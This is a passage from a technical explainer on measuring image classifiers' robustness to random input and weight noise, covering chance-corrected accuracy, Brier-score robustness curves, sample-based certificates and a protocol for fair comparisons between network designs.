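Comparisons between datasets also need a correction for chance. A CIFAR-10 network that falls from 90% to 10% has "kept" 11% of its accuracy, although its answers are worthless. The corrected share is

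$$\frac{a(\sigma) - 1/K}{a(0) - 1/K},$$

where $a(\sigma)$ is the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$ and $K$ the number of classes. It is zero at chance on every balanced dataset.

### Robustness curves

Accuracy ignores how confident a network is. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the Brier score instead. For a picture with correct class $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, it is

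$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2\Big],$$

and a network's score is the average over all test pictures. A perfect network scores 0. With ten balanced classes, equal probabilities give 0.45, while a network that always names the same class with full confidence gets 0.9. The score therefore separates two networks that both have chance accuracy.

Levene and Harris add fresh noise to the test set many times and look for the smallest value $\theta$ that the score stays below in 95% of the draws. Their robustness curve shows $\theta$ divided by the clean score, for every $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. They fit it with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve whose two halves need not be symmetrical:

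$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(\sigma - c)}\big),$$

where $d$ and $a$ are the lower and upper limits, $b$ sets the steepness and $c$ is the point of fastest growth. For an MLP on MNIST with noise on every pixel, the curve reached twice the clean score at $\sigma = 0.15$ and had a fitted upper limit of 31. The clean score was 0.0137, so the limit is about 0.43, close to the value for equal probabilities.

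The 95% bound is estimated from a limited number of draws and applies only to the average score over this test set under this kind of noise, not to any single picture. Averaging over 1,000 pictures evens out most of the randomness, so the bound should lie close to the ordinary average.

Levene and Harris describe $\sigma$ as a multiple of each input's standard deviation. For MNIST pixels, that standard deviation is typically about 0.26, and it is zero in corners that are always black. Their $\sigma$ of 0.15 would then mean noise of only about 0.04 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and ordinary MNIST networks lose little accuracy at that level. The program may have used a different scale for MNIST. Checking the code would show whether it did.

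They also rank datasets by an index that uses only $b$ and $c$. It puts a small dataset on cancer deaths first and MNIST last, although the error for cancer deaths doubled at $\sigma = 0.055$, a much lower value than for MNIST. The index does not include the height of the curves, so it measures when the damage occurs relative to its maximum, not how large the damage is.

### Certificates from random samples

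Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, give a guarantee for a single picture. They choose a noise distribution, draw $N$ noisy copies and compute for each the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus that of one rival class. If no margin is negative and

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

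then the rival overtakes the correct class with probability at most $\epsilon$. The risk that lucky samples produce a false certificate is at most $\delta$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this takes 25,026 copies, however large the network is.

A simpler argument requires fewer noisy copies. If noise changed the label with probability above $\epsilon$, all $N$ copies would keep the correct label with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives about 11,500 copies, and the test covers all other classes at once.

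Anderson and Sojoudi find the largest tolerable noise by repeating the test for uniform noise on $[-\alpha, \alpha]$ with different values of $\alpha$. For an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the largest tolerable $\alpha$ averaged 0.57 over ten pictures at $\epsilon = 0.001$, or $\sigma = 0.33$. An earlier method, PROVEN, reached only 0.013, because it starts from a worst-case analysis that becomes very loose in deep networks.

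The certificate holds only for the picture, network and noise distribution tested. Testing brighter backgrounds or correlated noise requires new samples. The certificate also gives no protection against an attacker, since there can still be a perturbation that random sampling would almost never find.

### A protocol for fair comparisons

A comparison of two designs is much easier to trust if the researchers do the following:

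1. *Give the noise in pixels from 0 to 1 and measure it again after clipping.* This prevents the fourfold errors in the first table and shows how much noise the network really received.

2. *Compare the designs at equal clean accuracy and again with equal training.* Either comparison alone can mislead, as when ConwayNet's advantage on an MLP disappeared with longer training. The training recipe matters too. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 designs with the same techniques and found CNNs of comparable size more robust than transformers on ImageNet-C. Comparing downloaded models would have mixed the effect of the design with that of the recipe.

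3. *Train several copies and draw the noise several times.* A single lucky copy can look like a better design. In four comparisons by Cohen and Gilmore, new pixel noise changed the average gain by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, while the gain on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3.1 to 8.9 points between pairs of networks. Extra copies are therefore worth more than extra draws of pixel noise. Weight noise needs many draws, because one draw affects every picture in the same way.

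4. *Show the whole curve down to chance.* A single noise level can hide a crossing. When Cohen and Gilmore extended their tests from five severities to nine, the small CNN's average gain on EMNIST shrank from 32.8 to 20.9 points, and the MLP's changed from +0.1 to −1.2. Shot noise is an exception, because a digit may remain recognisable at any practical level.

5. *Report input noise and weight noise separately.* A design can help with one and hurt with the other. Batch normalisation lowered the corruption error of VGG-19 in Gaussian pixel noise from 89% to 82% in the tests of Hendrycks and Dietterich, but networks with it were far more fragile when Fagbohungbe and Qian added noise to the weights.

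6. *Count the pictures with infinite or NaN logits.* Otherwise broken arithmetic can pass for chance accuracy. It could even pass for robustness: a certification program that rejects only negative margins would accept NaN, because the comparison "NaN < 0" is false.

7. *Disclose all noise in the training data, including pretraining.* Otherwise practice on the test can look like a better design. When Mu and Gilmer trained their simple CNN further on impulse noise, its accuracy on that noise rose from 95.2% to 98.7%, with no change in design. Training on 30 other kinds of damage raised it only to 95.8%. For models pretrained on web pictures, nobody may know exactly how much noise they have seen, so a fair test of a design has to train both versions on the same data.
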